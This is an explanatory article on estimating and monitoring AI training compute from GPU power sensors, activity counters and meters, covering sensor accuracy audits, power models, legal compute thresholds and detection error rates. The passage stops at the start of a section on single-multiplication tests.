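# Detecting unusual AI compute use from power and activity signals

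## What the signals are and who watches them

Monitoring AI compute use means estimating how much computing a set of chips is doing, and what kind, from physical and electronic readings. The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), which companies buy by the thousand to train and run AI models. A GPU draws more power under heavier load, and it has registers that count what it executes. Data-centre staff use such readings to bill customers, plan cooling and find broken hardware. More recently, AI governance researchers have asked whether the same readings could expose computing that somebody failed to declare, or had agreed not to do, without anyone inspecting the code or data.

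### Why computing costs power

A chip is a mass of transistors, which act as switches, joined by wires. To turn a wire from 0 to 1 the circuit charges it up to the supply voltage, and to turn it back the circuit drains the charge away. Each round trip converts a little electrical energy into heat, equal to the capacitance of the wire times the square of the voltage. Capacitance here means the amount of charge the wire and its attached transistors hold per volt. Adding up all the round trips in a second, and then what the chip uses even when nothing switches, gives the standard approximation:

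P = activity × capacitance × voltage² × frequency + static power

Frequency is the clock rate, between one and two billion cycles a second on a typical data-centre GPU. Capacitance is the total for the whole chip, which the design fixes. Activity is the average share of that capacitance charged in one clock cycle. It is close to zero in an idle unit and high when the arithmetic units are busy. Static power comes from leakage, the current that flows through transistors that are nominally off, and it grows as the chip warms.

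Activity is the term that depends most directly on the workload, so a monitor wants to know it, but a power meter measures only P. Suppose the chip's power management lowers the clock speed and voltage by 10 percent each. Switching power falls by 27 percent (0.9³ is about 0.73), while the work done per second falls by only 10 percent. Each operation (one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication) therefore uses about 19 percent less switching energy, so watts do not convert into operations at a fixed rate. Power also depends on the numbers being multiplied, since a stream of zeros flips few wires, and on the traffic between memory and the arithmetic units, which uses energy without adding to the operation count.

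### Where the readings come from

Activity counters are registers inside the chip that go up when some event happens, such as the chip executing an instruction, fetching a block from memory, or spending a cycle with a given unit busy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several that NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, already has, including counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic between chips. These counters come closer than any other signal to measuring the computation itself. But engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to alter the readings. Reading them can also be slow. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that collecting detailed counters with NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute adds 1,200 to 5,300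 percent to running time, which rules that tool out for continuous monitoring.

A sensor on the circuit board measures the incoming current and the voltage and multiplies them to get the power. Software can read the result through NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, along with the chip's other telemetry, which is data about its own state. Rahman and Tajdari built their monitor on nine NVML readings taken once a second: power, temperature, the clock rates of the processor cores and the memory, the amount of memory in use, the data rate in each direction over the link to the host computer, and two percentages for how busy the processor and the memory are. Taking these readings did not measurably slow the workload.

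The processor percentage, which NVML calls "GPU utilization", is the share of time during which the chip was running any program at all, so it can read 100 while most of the arithmetic units are idle. Counting operations requires a different figure, the share of the chip's maximum rate of operations that is in use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that language-model training typically reaches 20 to 60 percent on a closely related measure.

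Meters outside the chip range from a plug in the wall to the electricity meter of a whole building. They measure the combined power used by processors, fans and network switches, including losses in the power supply, and at building level they also include the cooling plant. The further a meter is from the chip, the more chips its reading combines. These readings don't pass through the chip's own software, so they can be used to check the chip's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari used a smart plug this way on one desktop machine. Ansari considers building-level metering usable today for coarse detection, but warns that power alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

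### How training and inference load a chip

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Using it mostly means multiplying matrices of weights by matrices that represent text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, each with four parts.

In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and produces predictions. This takes about two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the chip computes gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because the chip needs gradients for the inputs of every layer as well as for the weights. The total is roughly six operations per weight per token. Both passes consist of large matrix multiplications, which keep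 the arithmetic units busy and the power draw high.

In a common arrangement, different chips process different examples, so they have to exchange and average their gradients before any copy of the model can be updated. During the exchange, the network is busy and the arithmetic units are idle, unless engineers have overlapped the exchange with the backward pass. The optimizer then updates the weights. This step performs only a few operations on each number it fetches, so its speed is limited by memory. A large run repeats this cycle for two to four months. Power draw rises and falls nearly together across thousands of chips, and this regular pattern is one of the signals a detector can look for.

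Inference, the use of a trained model, has no backward pass or optimizer update. It has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, so the load resembles a forward pass in training. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active weights from memory again for each token.

An H100 can perform close to 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can fetch only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from memory, so it needs around 300 operations per byte to stay fully occupied. Decoding for a single user supplies only about one, because each weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations. Providers improve the ratio by serving as many users at once as they can, since each weight they fetch is then used for all of them. Even so, decode tends to keep the memory busy and leave the arithmetic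 units underused. The load also rises and falls with customer demand, which a training run's load does not.

Training and inference are becoming harder to tell apart. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives scores for them and then updates its weights, and much of the computing goes into producing the answers. Erben and colleagues note that newer training methods rely heavily on this kind of inference. A chip running such training can look for long stretches as if it were serving customers.

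### Who watches whom

A company that runs its own cluster can read every signal described above and knows what its engineers scheduled. It looks for failing hardware, idle chips, and the occasional intruder who has taken over an account to mine cryptocurrency. Only the intruder has much reason to disguise their activity.

Cloud providers rent chips to tenants who expect privacy, so they mostly can't inspect tenants' code or data. They do control the hardware and the host's operating system, while tenants control only the programs that run on top. Ansari notes that providers already record chip-hours, types of chip, network layout, power draw and traffic for billing and fraud detection. But each provider can see only its own machines, so if a tenant divides a training run among several providers, each sees only part of it.

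The hardest case is a verifier, such as a regulator or the inspectors of an international agreement, watching an operator it does not trust. The operator owns the chips and controls all the software on them, including the software that passes on the telemetry, so Rahman and Tajdari make their results for this case conditional on hardware that prevents forged readings. The operator also has trade secrets, which limit what the verifier may see. If the cloud provider and the AI developer are the same company, a possibility that Erben and colleagues raise, the cloud case can become this one, because the provider's records are no longer independent evidence.

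These differences determine how far a result generalizes. A detector that a company has proved on its own cluster has been tested against accidents and carelessness. A separate test is needed to show whether it would also catch an operator who knows how it works.

### What "anomalous" can mean

Under a rule that limits total compute, activity is anomalous when the number of operations passes the limit. The monitor can't determine this from a short stretch of signal. It has to add up the work of every participating chip over weeks or months, and any consistent error in its estimate of operations carries over into the total.

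Some rules apply to the kind of work the chips are doing, regardless of the amount. Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposed international agreement that would monitor and restrict large training runs while allowing inference. A monitor enforcing such a rule has to tell training from inference, and both from scientific computing or video rendering. It can make these distinctions from a window, a stretch of signal that is typically seconds long.

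In the remaining sense, activity is anomalous when it does not match a reference. Companies compare it with how the cluster usually behaves. A verifier would instead compare it with recordings of the work the operator has declared, and several proposals for checking declarations are based on this comparison.

Compute use can be unusual in one of these senses without being unusual in the others. A declared training run may exceed a legal limit while looking exactly like last month's work. Secretly adapting a small model breaks a ban on training, even though it uses a tiny fraction of the compute set by any current legal threshold. A faulty network cable can make a legitimate run look very odd. A study that reports success at "anomaly detection" has usually shown it for only one of these senses, and the result may not apply to the others.

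### Compute thresholds in law

The amount of compute matters legally because several laws attach duties to the number of operations used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and its provider takes on extra duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting. The provider itself must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the main changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, concern other matters, such as later dates for high-risk systems. The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

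California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Ziosi and twelve co-authors note in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. From October 2023 until it was rescinded in January 2025, the federal Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Nothing has replaced it, but a House bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) would use the same figure.

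To see what such numbers mean in hardware, take the formula that Erben and colleagues give for estimating training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak rate × time × utilization

Ten thousand H100s at 40 percent utilization perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they take about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and more than nine months to reach 10^26. Reaching 10^25 takes 58 days at 20 percent utilization and 19 days at 60 percent. An outsider who knows the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilization, can therefore estimate the total only to within a factor of three. Activity and power signals could narrow that range.

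Compute figures currently come from the developers. The European Commission's guidelines let providers estimate their own training compute from either GPU usage or the model's architecture, within a 30 percent margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, and its first formal requests, sent in August 2026, concerned safety, security and copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Ansari surveyed the EU, the United States and Britain in April 2026 and found no independent technical means of verifying reported compute in any of them.

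Erben and colleagues divide the problem into under-reported runs and undeclared ones. For a reported run, a regulator can ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them. But honest estimates may differ by a factor of two, and a provider who falsifies the inputs consistently will pass the comparison. Energy records could provide another estimate. An undeclared run has no report to check, so the regulator has to start with the hardware and find out who owns large clusters, who rents them, and what the chips are doing. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, which puts most of that evidence beyond the EU's direct reach.

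California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. As part of each review, the department must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under the law, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation.

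### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

A detector's detection rate is the share of target cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a detection rate of 98.9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent on runs that were not in its training data.

Suppose a cloud provider applied a detector with those rates to 10,000 jobs, of which 20 were hidden training runs. It would flag all 20, or perhaps miss one. It would also wrongly flag about 305 of the other 9,980 jobs, so only about one flag in sixteen would be correct. In the laboratory, the detector had the same error rates, but more than 97 percent of its flags were correct because well over half of the runs were training.

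It also matters whether a false alarm rate is measured per window or per job. An innocent 30-day job contains 86,400 windows of 30 seconds, so a rate of 3 percent per window would produce more than 2,500 false alarms unless the monitor combined windows before deciding whether to raise one.

Most detectors produce a score, and whoever runs them chooses the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the target cases but also flags more innocent ones. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set a low threshold and accept the extra inquiries. They expect a cloud provider to set a higher one because its false alarms affect paying customers.

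## Bench tests of power estimates: counters and sensors against a meter

An estimate of a chip's power is easiest to check on a laboratory bench, where the engineer can choose the program, control the cooling and wire a meter into the power supply. Engineers have tested two kinds of estimate this way: the output of a power model, which is a formula that converts activity counters into watts, and the reading from the chip's own power sensor. Nearly all of these engineers wanted to save electricity, and nobody was trying to disguise the chips' activity, so their error figures are close to a best case for someone monitoring chips for unusual use.

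A power model may still be useful to a monitor that can read a power sensor, because the model links power use to particular kinds of activity. If modelled and metered power differ, either the counters miss some activity or one of the readings is wrong.

### Building a power model

The standard formula for chip power contains an activity term that no instrument measures directly. A power model puts a weighted sum of counters in its place:

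P = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ

Each x is the rate of some event, each a is the number of watts added per unit of that rate, and a₀ is the power the chip draws when idle.

The first step is to choose which events to count. A chip can count hundreds of kinds of event, but only a few at a time, because it has few registers to count them in. In *Data-Driven Power Modeling and Monitoring via Hardware Performance Counters Tracking*, Mazzola, Ara and colleagues (2024) made this choice by running the same programs repeatedly on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and vehicles, until they had recorded every available event alongside the power. They fitted each event to the power separately, dropped those with no statistically reliable relation to it, and ranked the rest by correlation. Then they worked down the ranking and kept each counter that the hardware could run together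 with those already chosen. For the GPU, eight counters gave the best compromise between accuracy and computing effort.

Next, the engineer divides each count by the number of clock cycles in the same interval, as Nunez-Yanez, Nikov and colleagues do in *Run-Time Power Modelling in Embedded GPUs with Dynamic Voltage and Frequency Scaling* (2020). At half the clock speed, a program executes about half as many instructions per second but about the same number per cycle, so the per-cycle rate reflects the workload rather than the clock speed.

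Regression then finds the weights that minimize the squared differences between the formula's estimates and the metered power. The engineer repeats the fit at each clock setting, because voltage and frequency change the power associated with each event. Finally, the engineer tests the formula on programs not used in the fitting.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chip runs at 1 billion cycles a second and has two counters, one for arithmetic instructions and one for memory transfers. In one second, program A executes 800 million arithmetic instructions and makes 200 million memory transfers, or 0.8 instructions and 0.2 transfers per cycle.

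| Program (invented) | Instructions per cycle | Transfers per cycle | Metered power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 100 W |
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 330 W |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 270 W |

The idle row gives a₀ = 100 W. The other rows give two equations, 0.8a₁ + 0.2a₂ = 230 and 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 170, so a₁ = 250 W and a₂ = 150 W. (Real models have thousands of measurements and no exact solution, so they need regression.) The engineer then runs program C, which has 0.5 of each event per cycle. The formula gives 100 + 125 + 75 = 300 W and the meter shows 312 W, so the estimate is about 4 percent too low.

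Program D has only 0.1 of each event per cycle, so the formula gives 140 W. But D also uses a graphics unit that neither counter covers, and the meter reads 210 W. The estimate is 33 percent too low, and the error can't be detected from the counters alone.

Suppose the chip then drops to half its clock speed and 80 percent of its voltage while running program A. The counts per cycle don't change, but switching power falls to 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 of its former value. If 40 W of the original 330 W was static power, which depends on the voltage but not on the clock, the new total is about 290 × 0.32 + 40 × 0.64 = 118 W. A model that didn't include the clock setting would still give 330 W.

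### Early GPUs and small boards

The first GPU power models date from around 2010. Mei, Wang and Chu (2016), in *A Survey and Measurement Study of GPU DVFS on Energy Conservation*, sort them into two families. In one, engineers treat the chip as a set of components, write short programs that exercise one component at a time, and add up the results. Hong and Kim's model of this type for NVIDIA's GTX 280 had an error of 2.5 percent on the short programs and 9.2 percent on complete ones. GPUWattch, a simulator that built on their work, had an error of 9.9 percent on complete programs for a later chip.

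The other family treats the chip as a black box and relies on statistics alone. A neural network for an AMD card had an average error of 10 percent. Regressions by Abe and colleagues on several generations of NVIDIA cards had errors of 15 to 23.5 percent, with larger errors on newer cards.

These percentages can make a model look more accurate than it is. In a 2010 regression by Nagasaka and colleagues, which Mei and colleagues also describe, the constant term made up 70 percent of the estimate. If 70 percent of a chip's power is constant, a 10 percent error in the total is an error of a third in the part that depends on the workload, which is the part that matters for monitoring. The same model needed 13 counters on a chip with registers for four, so each program had to run several times. It also had no counter for reads from texture memory, a store designed for graphics. Nunez-Yanez and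 colleagues point out that the error reached 50 percent on some programs that used this memory, much like program D in the invented example.

Nunez-Yanez and colleagues limited themselves to four counters so that they could record them all in a single run. They tested the Tegra TX1, a processor for drones and robots. Its GPU drew between 1 and 13 W. They fitted a separate set of weights at each of 13 clock settings, using one collection of programs, and tested the weights on ten programs from another. The best sets of counters gave average errors below 5 percent. They then replaced the 13 sets of weights with a single set, fitted at a middle clock setting and scaled to the others by voltage and frequency. The error stayed at about 5 percent. When they scaled from the lowest or highest setting instead, the error grew considerably towards the other end of the range.

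One of their weights came out negative, which implies that a GPU uses less power when it is busier. Busy cycles and instruction counts rise and fall together, so regression can give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight and still fit the training programs well. The power estimate may then be wrong for an unfamiliar program in which the two don't move together. Mazzola and colleagues avoided this by not allowing negative weights.

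Heat was a larger problem. Power on the TX1 varied by more than 20 percent with temperature because of leakage, even with the same program, voltage and clock speed. Models without a temperature term became much less accurate on a hot chip. Nunez-Yanez and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy by making static power a function of temperature.

### Energy over a run and power at a moment

On the Jetson board, the GPU model of Mazzola and colleagues had an average error of 6 to 8 percent for the power at any one moment, depending on the clock setting. For the energy over the whole test set, the error was only 2.2 percent on average and 5.5 percent at most. They tested on a random 30 percent of their recorded data, which is an easier test than a fresh collection of programs. But the gap between the two figures is typical, and it has a simple cause. Momentary estimates are sometimes too high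 and sometimes too low, and in a sum these errors partly cancel:

typical error of the average ≈ √(b² + s²/n)

Here b is the bias, the part of the error that is the same in every reading, s is the size of the random part, and n is the number of independent readings. A hypothetical sensor with a bias of 2 percent and a random error of 8 percent is typically off by 8.2 percent on a single reading, 2.2 percent on an average of 100 readings, and 2.0 percent on an average of a million, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias.

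Some of the momentary error also comes from the sensor used as the reference. When Mazzola and colleagues ran their model for the board's CPU live, the average error was about 9 percent and the worst was 29 percent. They traced most of the error to abrupt changes in workload. The counters register such a change at once, but the board's power sensor lags, so the model may briefly be more accurate than the sensor.

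Chipmakers could build a power model into the chip. *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning* (Xie, 2022) describes APOLLO, a method for designing such a model. The model estimates power from which of the chip's internal signals, wires that carry a 0 or a 1, change in each clock cycle. The Neoverse N1, a server CPU from the British firm Arm, has more than 500,000 of these signals, so most of the work is picking a few that together track the power.

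Xie generated the training programs automatically, using a search that started from random instruction sequences, kept those that drew the most power, and recombined them over many generations. Power draw rose from low in the early generations to near the chip's maximum in the late ones, so about 300 of the programs were enough to cover the whole range evenly.

Xie then fitted a weight w to every signal at once, with a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The usual penalty, called the lasso, pulls on every weight with the same strength λ. If λ is large enough to eliminate nearly all the signals, it also shrinks the important weights too far. APOLLO uses a different penalty, whose pull weakens as the weight grows:

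pull on w = λ − |w|/γ while |w| is below γλ, and zero above that

The constant γ sets how large a weight must be to avoid the penalty. The penalty sets small weights to zero and leaves large ones almost unchanged. The final model comes from a second fit that uses only the signals whose weights are not zero.

For the Neoverse N1, a version of the model that used 159 signals, about 0.03 percent of the total, had an R² of 0.95 on 12 test programs that the chip's designers had written by hand. R² is the share of the variation in power that the model accounts for, and a perfect score is 1. The typical error in a single clock cycle was 9.4 percent, but average power over all the test programs was off by only 0.6 percent. If the errors had been independent between cycles, averaging over the 15,000 cycles would have reduced the error to less than 0.1 percent. Most of the 0.6 percent must therefore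 be bias, or error that persists over many cycles.

The circuit is small because it needs no multiplication. In each cycle it adds up the weights of the signals that changed. Xie estimates that it would occupy 0.2 percent of the processor's gate area and, with its wiring, add 0.9 percent to its power. These results are for CPUs and come from design software, which also calculated the reference power, not from measurements on a finished chip. Future chips could probably include a fine-grained power estimate for monitoring with little added area or power, but APOLLO needs its own wiring, so software can't add it to the GPUs already in data centres.

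### Models for data-centre GPUs

The errors are larger on the GPUs that train AI models. In *Wattchmen*, Tran, Maiterth and colleagues (2026) estimate the energy each type of instruction uses. No type can be run alone, because even a loop that repeats a single addition needs other instructions to control it. So they wrote or adapted 90 test programs containing 90 types of instruction in different proportions, and solved the resulting 90 equations together. They ran each program until the GPU's power and temperature had settled. They subtracted from the measured energy what the GPU uses when idle and the extra it uses when awake but not working, and attributed the rest to the instructions.

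Tests of the model covered 16 workloads, including matrix multiplication, small neural networks and scientific codes. Its average error in estimating energy was 14 percent on the V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017, 11 percent on its successor, the A100, and 12 percent on the H100. The error tended to be larger for programs that used the GPU inefficiently, where constant and static power made up about 80 percent of the energy.

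An older model, AccelWattch, gave a more worrying result for a monitor because its error grew sharply on a different version of the same chip. *EnergAIzer* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists published errors of 7.5 and 9.2 percent for two versions of AccelWattch on chips of the V100's generation. When Tran and colleagues applied it to V100s in another cluster, its average error was 32 percent. These V100s had a higher power limit than the original (300 W rather than 250 W), a higher top clock speed and half as much memory. On water-cooled V100s in a supercomputer, the error was only 17 percent, but that was because the cooler chips happened to use about 12 percent less energy, which brought the true values closer to AccelWattch's unchanged estimates.

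So a model can fail on a chip with the same name in another building, or on a new chip. The H100 introduced new instructions for multiplying matrices, and Tran and colleagues had directly worked out energies for only 66 percent of the instructions in their H100 workloads. They gave most of the others the average energy of similar instructions, which cut the error from 16 to 12 percent.

Lee and colleagues estimate GPU power without using counters. AI programs consist mostly of a few standard operations, such as matrix multiplication, which software libraries divide into blocks in predictable ways. Their method uses the sizes of the matrices and the way the library divides them to calculate how busy each part of the GPU will be, and then how much power the GPU will draw. This takes 1.8 seconds on average, while collecting the same information with NVIDIA's profiler took 8.5 to 35 minutes per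 workload. The average error of the power estimates was 8 percent on GPUs of the A100's generation and 7 percent on the H100.

Their measurements also show that a program's running time is a poor guide to its power draw. Two matrix multiplications took a similar time, but one drew 54 W and the other 150 W. The work was unevenly spread across the GPU's processors, and running time depends on the busiest processor, while power depends on all of them. In another pair, better use of the cache, a small memory close to the processors, reduced the power from 236 to 197 W. A verifier could use this method to calculate how much power declared work should draw, but couldn't use it for an unknown program, because it requires the matrix sizes.

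Accurate totals can also hide errors that cancel. An energy model may overestimate the energy used by arithmetic and underestimate the energy used by memory. These errors may cancel for one workload but not for another with a different mix of the two. *TokenJoule* (2026) guards against this by checking predicted activity before converting it into energy. The test covered 151 runs of training, prefill and decode on language models with 0.36 to 30 billion weights. Predicted matrix operations and memory traffic differed from counter readings by an average of 3.3 percent on the A100 and 6.6 percent on the H100.

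Even a perfect count of matrix instructions doesn't record the values they operate on, which affect the energy used. *TokenJoule* puts the energy of a 16-bit matrix operation on the A100 at 0.70 picojoules, but at 0.37 picojoules for operations on padding, the filler that rounds a matrix up to a convenient size. The instruction counter goes up by the same amount in both cases.

Another problem is that Tran and colleagues used NVML, which reads the GPU's own sensor, as their reference for true energy. Their 11 to 14 percent is therefore the difference between two estimates and does not include any error in the sensor.

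### The audit of NVIDIA's power sensor

Intel introduced RAPL (Running Average Power Limit), an interface that reports the energy use of a processor and its memory, with the Sandy Bridge processors of 2011. Those chips estimated energy use with a model based on activity counters. Intel began measuring current instead with the Haswell generation, from 2013. RAPL supplies about a thousand readings a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025).

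NVIDIA made a similar change. Its older and cheaper GPUs estimated power from activity signals, while its better cards since the Kepler generation of 2012 have had a shunt, a resistor of a few thousandths of an ohm in the supply line. The voltage across the shunt shows how much current is flowing. Researchers mostly trusted the resulting readings. In *Part-Time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) looked at seven studies that had used the sensor. Five gave no details of their method, and the other two assumed that the sensor sampled evenly. NVIDIA's documentation gave its accuracy as ±5 W.

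To test this, Yang and colleagues ran a square-wave load on more than 70 GPUs, from the earliest models that reported power to the H100. Each GPU did a chain of multiplications and additions for a set time, slept for a set time, and then repeated the cycle. The length of the chain controlled the duration of each burst, and the number of processors in use controlled its power. For the 20 or so cards in their own laboratory, they also placed a meter between the power supply and the card and recorded 5,000 readings a second. The meter did not measure one minor supply line, which can carry up to 10 W.

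Under a steady load, the sensor's readings followed the meter in an almost perfectly straight line, but the slope was slightly wrong. The error was therefore proportional to the power drawn, in most cases within ±5 percent, rather than a fixed number of watts. This is expected with a shunt resistor, because manufacturers specify its tolerance as a percentage. On a GPU drawing 700 W, 5 percent is 35 W, seven times the promised 5 W. The slope varied from card to card with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer.

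The second fault was that a sensor can miss part of the power use between readings. On most recent cards the reading updates every 100 milliseconds, so the researchers ran a square wave that also repeated every 100 milliseconds. If the sensor averages over the whole interval, each reading covers one burst and one sleep, and the readings should stay level, halfway between the two. They did on the RTX 3090, a gaming card. On the A100 they swung up and down, so its sensor was averaging over only part of the interval. The researchers then simulated sensors with different averaging times and found that 25 milliseconds best reproduced the real readings. The A100's power during the other 75 milliseconds of each interval has no effect on the reading.

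This method doesn't need a meter because the shape of the load is known in advance. Yang and colleagues could therefore also use it on GPUs in remote clusters, where they found the same 25-millisecond window on the H100.

The gap matters most for short programs. In one test, an A100 ran the same code four times within 325 milliseconds, and the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 W depending on which moments the sensor sampled. Across nine ordinary programs, including image recognition and a language model, energy estimates based on uncorrected readings from a single run were off by 39 percent on average.

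Yang and colleagues reduced this error to about 5 percent with several precautions. They ran four separate trials, repeating each program at least 32 times or for at least five seconds in each. On GPUs with a sampling gap, they inserted eight short pauses so that the sensor would sample different parts of the program. They discarded the readings from the start of each run, when the sensor still lagged, and shifted the rest in time to match the activity. The remaining error was almost entirely each card's slope error, and correcting the card's readings against a meter would remove nearly all of it.

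### Newer drivers and newer chips

The audit is three years old, and its results already depended on the driver, the NVIDIA software that passes on the readings. In spring 2023, NVIDIA added separate options for "instant" and "average" readings. The default reading also changed, then later changed back on some cards.

| GPU | Option or driver | Time averaged | New value every |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | default | 10 ms | 20 ms |
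| A100 | all drivers tested | 25 ms | 100 ms |
| H100 | "instant" | 25 ms | 100 ms |
| H100 | default and "average" | 1 s | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, RTX 4090 | default, driver 530 | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| RTX 3090, RTX 4090 | default, earlier and later drivers | 1 s | 100 ms |

On the H100, the gap affects software that requests the instant reading. The default reading averages over a full second, which covers the gap but smooths out any change shorter than that. Yang and colleagues also examined the GH200, which combines an H100-type GPU and a CPU in one package. Its sensor averaged over just 20 of every 100 milliseconds for the GPU. The "instant" option, which should show the GPU's power, also included the power of the CPU and apparently the memory.

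van der Vlugt and colleagues provide a more recent check. Their PowerSensor3 is an open-source meter that takes 20,000 readings a second and costs less than €100 in parts. Over 50 hours under a constant load, its average readings varied by only 0.09 W. They connected it to an RTX 4000 Ada, an NVIDIA workstation card from the generation after the A100's, and ran arithmetic for about two seconds. The instant reading from NVML agreed reasonably well with the meter on the overall level, but it missed the brief dips between one batch of work and the next. The one-second average was useless for a program this short. On an AMD W7700, by contrast, the built-in sensor matched the meter closely, so the weakness lies in NVIDIA's design and isn't inherent in sensors on the card.

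Neither study includes Blackwell, NVIDIA's successor to the H100 generation of data-centre GPUs. Anyone who wants to monitor Blackwell chips would have to repeat the square-wave test on them, and again after driver updates.

### Consequences for a monitor

A monitor can't use most of the precautions that worked on the bench, because it doesn't control the operator's program and so can't repeat it or insert pauses. But it can collect readings over a long period. Suppose a load switches evenly between 100 and 400 W, and a monitor reads an A100 once a second, as Rahman and Tajdari's monitor does with its GPUs. Each reading covers 25 milliseconds, so the monitor samples only 2.5 percent of the running time, and a single reading may be 150 W away from the true average of 250 W. After an hour it has 3,600 readings. If these fall at unrelated points in the load's cycle, the typical error of their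 average is 150/√3,600 = 2.5 W, or 1 percent. The gaps between readings therefore add little error to an estimate of energy over days or weeks.

The slope errors also shrink when a monitor adds up readings from many chips. If 10,000 cards have independent errors of about 5 percent, their combined reading is off by about 0.05 percent. Yang and colleagues warn that such cancellation is likely but not guaranteed. A shared cause, such as a batch of resistors that all read low, would bias the total no matter how many cards it included. A verifier could check for this by metering a random sample of the cards.

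Over short windows, a monitor that takes one reading a second can't follow any pattern that repeats faster than every two seconds. If a training step lasts ten seconds, the readings will show its broad rise and fall. The pauses within the step, when chips exchange gradients or update weights, last a few tens of milliseconds, so the readings will mostly miss them or catch them at random. A detector that relies on such details needs an external meter or a faster sensor.

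Driver updates can cause false alarms. If the default reading changes from a one-second to a 100-millisecond average, the same workload looks much more jagged. A monitor that compares current readings with a reference from before the update may flag work that hasn't changed. To prevent this, it has to record the driver version and the option it used with every reading.

Comparing modelled with metered power can also miss small loads. A model with an average error of 12 percent is typically off by 84 W for a 700 W GPU, so uncounted activity that draws less than this would usually go unnoticed. The comparison is more sensitive if the verifier uses its own meter to fit the model to the same type of GPU, at the same temperatures and clock speeds. A model fitted to the chip's built-in sensor would reproduce that sensor's errors, so the two would agree even when both were wrong.

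## Tests of compute estimates: from counters and energy to operations

To compare a training run with a legal threshold, a monitor has to convert its readings into a count of operations. The developer can calculate this count from the sizes of the matrices in its code. An outsider without the code has to infer it from the hardware. Engineers have tested two ways to do this. One uses an activity counter that records how often the chip's matrix-multiplying units are busy. The other measures the energy the chip has used and divides it by the energy per operation.

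### Counting busy cycles

NVIDIA developed the counter method to find wasted capacity in its own clusters. An internal review had put average training utilization at about 20 percent, but figures were available for only about a fifth of the workloads, and some of those were wrong. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) proposed a measure called Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU), which needs no information about the program.

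An H100 contains 132 processors. Each has ordinary arithmetic units and tensor cores, which multiply blocks of two matrices in a single instruction. In one clock cycle, a processor's tensor cores can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers, while its ordinary units can perform 256 on 32-bit numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up about 99.8 percent of the operations in a transformer layer, the building block of language models, so OFU measures only the tensor cores' work.

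A counter called tensor pipe activity gives the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores are executing instructions. If they perform their maximum number of operations in every busy cycle, this share equals operations per cycle divided by the maximum per cycle. But the number of cycles in a second varies, because the chip lowers its clock speed to limit heat and power. Pedersen and colleagues therefore multiply by the ratio of clock speeds:

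OFU = tensor pipe activity × (actual clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Multiplying OFU by the chip's peak rate gives operations per second. The peak rate is the number of processors, times the operations each can perform per cycle, times the maximum clock speed. For 16-bit numbers on an H100, the peak rate is 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second.

Suppose an H100 runs for a day with a tensor pipe activity of 45 percent and a clock speed of 1,500 MHz:

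OFU = 0.45 × 1,500 / 1,830 = 0.369

operations per second = 0.369 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 3.65 × 10^14

operations per day = 3.65 × 10^14 × 86,400 = 3.15 × 10^19

Ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 32 days. With 8-bit numbers, the counter would show the same reading, but the chips would do twice as many operations per busy cycle and reach that total in about 16 days. OFU works as a percentage for any number format, but converting it into operations requires knowing the format.

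The maximum clock speed is easy to get wrong. Most of the H100's circuitry can run at 1,980 MHz, but the tensor cores run no faster than 1,830 MHz for the usual AI formats, and NVIDIA's published peak rate assumes the lower figure. Using 1,980 MHz in the OFU formula and then multiplying by the published peak would give a total almost 8 percent too low.

### Tests on single multiplications

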